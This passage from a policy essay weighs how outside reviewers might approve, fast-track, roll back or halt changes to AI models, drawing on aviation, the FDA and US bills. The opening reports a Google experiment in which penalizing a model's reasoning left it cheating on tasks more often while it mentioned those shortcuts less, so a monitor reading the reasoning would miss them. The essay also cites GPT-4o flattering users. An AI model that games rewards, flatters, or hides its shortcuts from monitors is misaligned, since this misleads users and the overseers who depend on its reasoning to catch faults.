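On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. Shortcuts the model mentioned openly fell by only about 10 percent. Suspicious wording fell much more, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly or in different terms. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more often.

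Google also examined a similar run in which the scoring system could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since a model may find more of them during training anyway. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

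Google's general policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and it gave this run as an example of why. A developer can instead penalize the shortcut, if it has a test that detects shortcuts from the finished work. An outside reviewer would need the same kind of test, because the model's reasoning may no longer show the shortcuts that the correction was supposed to stop.

### Which differences favor speed

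Some of the differences from avionics make a quick decision safer, and others make it riskier.

| | Airliner software | AI models | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Mechanics load the software on each aircraft | The developer changes a hosted model centrally | Faster approval |
| Rollback | Needs an earlier version that is safe and approved for the aircraft | Needs an earlier model that the developer can still run | Faster approval |
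| Versions in use | The manufacturer may not know which version each airline has | The developer of a hosted model can know exactly | Faster approval |
| Tracing a behavior | Links connect requirements, code and tests | No such links exist for the weights | More testing |
| Side effects | Engineers can list the components that a change affects | Training may alter apparently unrelated behavior | More testing |
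| Exposure | The fix reaches the fleet gradually | Hundreds of millions of people may get the change within days | More testing |
| Released copies | An authority can order owners to correct or ground aircraft | Nobody can recall downloaded weights | More testing |

The case for fast approval is stronger when a developer can install fixes centrally. A month saved on approval makes little difference when owners have five years to install a fix, as with the Bombardier head-up displays. If an AI developer can install a fix in a day, a 30-day review would account for almost the entire delay. Users would normally keep using the faulty model during those 30 days, unless the developer withdrew it or found a stopgap.

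Developers can also release a change to a small share of users first, so that fewer people are exposed to a mistake. This protects people only if someone is looking for the right problem. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update this way, but it didn't help because the company measured whether the first users liked the model.

Easy rollback has a similar limit. It strongly supports approving a change quickly if any harm would be obvious, as the flattery was within three days. It protects much less against a fault like the unmentioned shortcuts, which could persist because nobody knows there is anything to undo. Rollback also requires the developer to keep the earlier model available. US airlines could stay on 737 software from 2017, but ChatGPT users will lose GPT-5.6 whether or not they like its successor. Some of them consider GPT-6.2 inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*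 (Blake, 2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack the advantages of central control. Their developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it or delete the old one. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back its GPT-4o update if it had released the weights. Publishing weights does let outsiders look for side effects, and the Google team that studied beliefs about consciousness used open-weight models from Meta and Google. But any fault they find will remain in copies already downloaded, so the case for thorough testing before release is strongest for these models.

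## Choosing approval rules for AI behavior changes

No US federal law requires an outside body to approve changes to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before users receive them. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide which changes it covers, what happens in an emergency and how long the reviewer may take. A loose rule lets harmful changes through, but a strict one can keep a known fault in use while the fix awaits approval.

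### What exists in December 2026

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
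| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government may block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its sponsors also promised civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, a model would change seven or eight times in that period.

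The Trump administration already influences AI model releases without a statute. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of one of its models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July, a White House official denied giving such approvals, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

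The administration finalized a voluntary AI testing framework in August but had still not published it the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the public does not know which models it covers. This secrecy is a particular problem for safety fixes because outsiders cannot tell whether a corrected model must be reviewed again.

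Outside assessors also work at two of the leading developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other assessors, who publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors at both companies do not approve releases.

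OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### Approving the document or the model

An outside body could approve the document that describes a model's intended behavior, such as Anthropic's constitution, and leave training to the developer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The participants helped write these principles but could not ratify them or block later amendments.

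In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further, proposing that citizens deliberate on the principles themselves and that "AI courts" develop case law on how to apply them. That case law could change what the document requires in practice without a formal amendment.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, covers a different document, the framework in which a developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. Large developers would have to publish any material change to it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Publication lets outsiders object to a change, which is much weaker than letting them stop it.

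Requiring ratification of changes to the document that describes a model's intended behavior would make it harder for a developer to lower its standards quietly. But ratification is a poor check on the behavior itself. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, made GPT-4o violate the Model Spec even though the Spec's text had not changed. The ratifying body would need to test whether the model still follows the document, and if it could reject a model that fails, it would be approving behavior changes as well as text.

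### Which changes need approval

Requiring approval for every change would catch small edits with unexpected effects, such as the instruction that lowered Claude Code's performance by 3 percent. But if a developer makes one change a week and each review takes 30 days, about four changes will be under review at any time (30 ÷ 7). Reviewers would have to test each one without knowing which of the others would be in the released product. Developers would probably respond by saving changes for a few large releases, as aircraft manufacturers do.

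A rule covering only new models would avoid the queue but be easy to evade. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name, and a developer could skip review by calling almost anything an update.

The drafters of the Great American AI Act seem to have seen the need for a threshold. Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" as separate defined terms. Agreeing on such definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

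The best available approach is probably to sort changes by their effect, as aviation authorities do with software changes, rather than by the number of lines of code changed. A rule might require approval for new weights and for anything that weakens protection against catastrophic misuse, but let a developer tighten a filter first and report it afterward. Tightening can also do harm. For example, a filter that blocks questions about poisons may block a parent whose child has swallowed cleaning fluid. But the developer can usually undo the change quickly.

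A developer knows a change's effect only after testing it, so the outside body could specify a common set of tests for every change. It could keep some of them secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. A change that stayed within set limits on all the tests would go ahead without a full review.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

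The FDA's guidance, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes three parts of a plan:

- **The modifications:** a specific list of what the manufacturer intends to change.
- **The protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update.
- **The impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

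A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows the company to retrain it on images from new scanners. The updated version can go straight to hospitals only if it still finds at least 95 percent of bleeds and raises false alarms on no more than 10 percent of healthy scans. If the company wants the program to look for tumors as well, it needs a new FDA review, because that is a different use.

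The FDA accepted such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020, it authorized Caption Health's software, which guides users as they take heart ultrasound images, along with a plan for future modifications. Such plans are voluntary. They suit devices like this one because the task is narrow and the manufacturer can define success in advance.

A plan does not help with faults that nobody foresaw, but FDA guidance from 2017 addresses some of them for devices that reached the market by showing they were equivalent to an existing one. A manufacturer probably needs no new clearance for a software change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, or solely to return the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared. The same rule could work for AI models if the reviewer had approved measurable limits on behavior, but it would be harder to apply because retraining that restores one behavior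 may alter another.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception in Article 43(4). Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must check that a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must repeat this conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

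This exception involves less outside control than the FDA's plans because, for many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act covers general-purpose models under separate rules that do not require such an assessment.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for those products. Even on the original timetable, providers would have had only four months to use the exception, so it offers little evidence about how well advance approval works.

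A plan for a general-purpose model might let the developer retrain it to flatter users less, as long as its scores for accuracy, refusing dangerous requests and several other behaviors stayed within agreed limits. But no plan written in advance would have listed a side effect like the goblins in OpenAI's models. Advance approval therefore makes most sense for changes that a developer makes often and can reverse, with tests that cover much more than the behavior the developer means to change.

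### Whether an urgent fix should wait

The case for reviewing a fix first depends on how much harm the wait does and how much harm the review prevents. A simple calculation compares them:

- h is the harm the unfixed fault does each day.
- T is the number of days the review takes.
- q is the probability that an unreviewed fix is bad.
- r is the share of bad fixes that the review catches.
- B is the total harm a bad fix does if it is released.

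If the developer releases the fix at once, the expected harm is qB. If the fix waits for review, the old fault does harm for T days, and some bad fixes still get through:

Expected harm with review first = hT + q(1 − r)B

Review first is better when this total is smaller than qB, which simplifies to:

qrB > hT

Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm a day and reviewing its fix takes 30 days, so waiting for the review allows 30 units of harm. If one fix in ten is bad and the review catches half of the bad ones, the review stops a bad fix 5% of the time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a bad fix would do more harm than the existing fault does in 600 days (30 / 0.05).

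That threshold moves a long way when the circumstances change:

| Situation during the review | What changes | Review first is better if B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty model stays in use | Nothing | 600 |
| The developer switches off a minor feature that contains the fault | h falls to 0.1, the cost of losing the feature | 60 |
| The developer switches off a service that people badly need | h rises to 2 | 1,200 |
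| The developer returns to an earlier model with a smaller fault | h falls to 0.2 | 120 |
| A faster reviewer does equally good work | T falls to 3 | 60 |
| A faster reviewer misses most bad fixes | T falls to 3 and r to 0.1 | 300 |

A halt makes a long review easier to justify only when losing the service does less harm than the fault. The 737 MAX grounding met that condition, since no passengers were exposed to the old software while the FAA searched for further dangers. Shutting down a model that hospitals use to check prescriptions might do more harm than the fault.

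The last two rows also show that a faster review isn't always better. In the last row, a three-day review is better than none if B exceeds 300, but the careful 30-day review is better than either if B exceeds 675. A reviewer might therefore use the quick review for most fixes and the long one for those that could do the most damage.

### Releasing first and reviewing later

A third possibility is to release an urgent fix immediately and review it while people use it. A bad fix with B at 1,200 could do 4 units of harm a day for 300 days, or all 1,200 on the first day. The other numbers are the same as before, and the developer withdraws any fix that the review rejects on day 30.

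| Rule | Expected harm if the damage is gradual | Expected harm if the damage is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Release without review | 120 | 120 |
| Release first, review later | 66 | 120 |
| Review first | 90 | 90 |

When the damage is gradual, a later review limits the harm from a bad fix to 120 units half the time, so the expected harm is 0.1 × (0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 1,200) = 66. When the damage is immediate, the review comes too late to prevent any of it.

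This is a good argument for allowing urgent fixes to be deployed before approval when their side effects would be limited and reversible. A change that might help someone build a biological weapon should wait for approval, however urgent the fault it corrects. Aviation law is stricter, since even an emergency directive does not let airlines install unapproved software.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. Nobody knows q, r or B precisely for a new fix, and r may be close to zero for flattery if the reviewer has no test for it. If review rejects the fix, the old fault continues until the developer produces another fix. The people harmed by the old fault may also differ from those a bad fix would harm, and an average doesn't show that difference.

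Review can also change how developers behave. A company that expects an outsider to examine its evidence may test more carefully, which lowers q before the review begins. But if reporting a fault leads to months of paperwork, the company may be slower to look for one.

### Whether to approve rollback in advance

The argument for approving rollback in advance is that the earlier model has already passed review and served real users. Airlines corrected almost all the affected A320s in three days because authorities had already approved the previous software. If an AI developer had to wait 30 days for permission to withdraw an update like GPT-4o's, the review would do more harm than good.

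Still, a rollback can bring back old faults, as returning to the oldest A320 software would have done. An old AI model might also be vulnerable to more recently discovered ways around its safeguards.

A rule could require developers to name an earlier model as the fallback for each new one. The developer would keep the fallback ready to run and repeat a short set of safety tests on it, perhaps every month, using newly discovered attacks. If the fallback failed, the developer would have to name another or agree on a way to restrict the service. Maintaining a model that may never be used again costs money, but without this requirement, a developer could have approval to roll back and no model that is ready and safe to use.

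### Who may order a fix or a halt

A developer usually knows its model best and can act fastest, but it also loses revenue when it halts a service. That is the main reason to give someone else the power to order one. Several bills would do so:

| Proposal | Who gives the order | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Secretary of Commerce | After a written finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
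| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | In emergencies, almost as soon as the bill became law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | When a model in use causes catastrophic harm |

The Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This would allow action before a full finding, which takes time. After the first MAX crash, the FAA had to act within days, before its engineers had finished their risk analysis.

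Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the Homeland Security proposal. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut off a model, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model. For a company at that threshold, the maximum daily fine is about 15 times the model's average daily revenue, so ignoring the order would lose the company money.

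All three powers are meant for catastrophes. They would not have applied to the flattering version of GPT-4o, and they might not apply to a model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice. To let the reviewer compel ordinary safety fixes, a drafter would have to add a power more like the airworthiness directive, with a lower threshold and milder orders.

Officials could misuse a broad power to punish a company or influence what a model tells people about politics. Written reasons, a short time limit and quick access to a court would reduce that danger. An unpublished framework provides none of these protections, so even people who think the administration has used its influence well have a reason to prefer a statute.

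A drafter can also make halts too difficult. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is under current law.

### What deadline binds the reviewer

US aviation rules set no fixed deadline for approving a software fix, so a careful reviewer has time to follow up an unexpected test result. FAA testing of the first MAX fix uncovered a computer fault that a hurried approval would have missed. But open-ended review lengthens the wait for an AI fix by a larger proportion, because installation adds so little to it.

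The effect of a review deadline depends mainly on what happens when it passes. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release but let developers go ahead if the evaluators did not finish in time. The evaluators also could not block a release. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if the evaluating agency had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

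Treating a reviewer's silence as approval puts pressure on the reviewer, but developers could exploit this by submitting many changes at once. Treating silence as refusal protects against that but gives the reviewer little reason to hurry. Neither default suits every change. The rule could grant temporary permission for a reversible fix to a fault that is hurting people, and require the developer to wait when a model has new dangerous capabilities.

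The time limit for a review should start only when the developer has submitted complete evidence, and it should pause while the reviewer waits for the developer's answers. Boeing's final documents reached the FAA 33 days before the MAX's return. A 60-day deadline that ran from Boeing's first incomplete submission would have forced the FAA to decide on software that was still changing. To stop reviewers from using this rule to delay decisions, the law could require them to identify everything missing within a few days of each submission.

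### When temporary permission expires

Temporary permission can easily become permanent. Airlines could use restarts as a stopgap for the 787 for more than four and a half years. An AI developer allowed to run an unreviewed fix would have little reason to finish the paperwork if skipping it had no consequences.

An expiry date solves this problem, but automatically returning to the previous model could bring back the fault that made the fix urgent. A better rule would depend on who is late. If the developer has not submitted its evidence, it should have to restrict the affected feature or use an approved fallback. If the reviewer has not finished, the permission could continue for a short, fixed period, with a published explanation. The reviewer could still withdraw it at once if the fix proved dangerous.

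The deadline should be set from the release of the fix. Congress tied the MAX retrofit to the approval of another aircraft, so problems unrelated to the retrofit delayed it. A rule that let temporary permission last until "the next major model" would have the same weakness, and the developer would control when that model was released.

### Preventing misuse of the fast route

If safety fixes get faster approval, developers will have a reason to call other changes safety fixes. Suppose a company retrains a model to give fewer false medical answers and, in the same update, makes it encourage longer conversations. The first change might deserve faster approval, but the second is commercial. Reviewers may not notice the second change, because both end up in the same weights.

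Part of the answer is to borrow the FDA's word "solely". A developer could use the fast route only if it declared that the update had no purpose other than the safety fix, listed every change to the training data and rewards, and gave the reviewer access to the old and new versions. An update should be disqualified if it contains anything the fix does not need, but not just because it has a commercial benefit, since some safety fixes also save money or please customers.

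Audits after release could check those declarations. If skipping a month of review is worth $10 million to a developer and auditors check one urgent fix in five, the penalty for a false declaration has to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable. That assumes audits catch every false declaration they examine. If they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. Losing access to the fast route for a year might deter a developer more than either fine.

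Reviewers risk more blame for approving a bad fix than for delaying a good one, because the public can identify the victims of a bad fix and the official who signed it, while people hurt by the old fault may never learn that a correction existed. Suppose a reviewer feels the full blame for harm from a bad fix but only a tenth of the blame for harm during the wait. In the basic example, that reviewer will insist on a full review whenever B exceeds 60, although waiting does more harm than good until B reaches 600.

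Airlines and Boeing lost money every day the MAX was grounded, so the FAA heard many complaints about delay. Users of a faulty chatbot are less organized, so a reviewer would probably hear fewer complaints from them. To make the effects of delay more visible, a law could require the reviewer to publish how long each fix waited and an estimate of the harm the fault did in that time. Someone independent of both the reviewer and the developer should make the estimate, since both would have reasons to skew it.

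Reviewers who depend on developers for income have the opposite incentive, to approve too readily. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required an annual report to Congress on whether verification organizations were independent of the AI industry. Such a report could expose a lack of independence but would not change who pays the organizations.

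Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that monitors inside AI companies should be "truly independent." Working inside a company lets monitors see a fix more clearly while engineers are still developing it, which can shorten the review, but they may be reluctant to refuse people they see every day. Rotating the monitors and having a regulator assign and pay them would help keep them independent, although new arrivals would need time to learn how the company's models work. The FAA's late discovery of how MCAS worked shows how dangerous it can be when reviewers don't understand the system they are reviewing.
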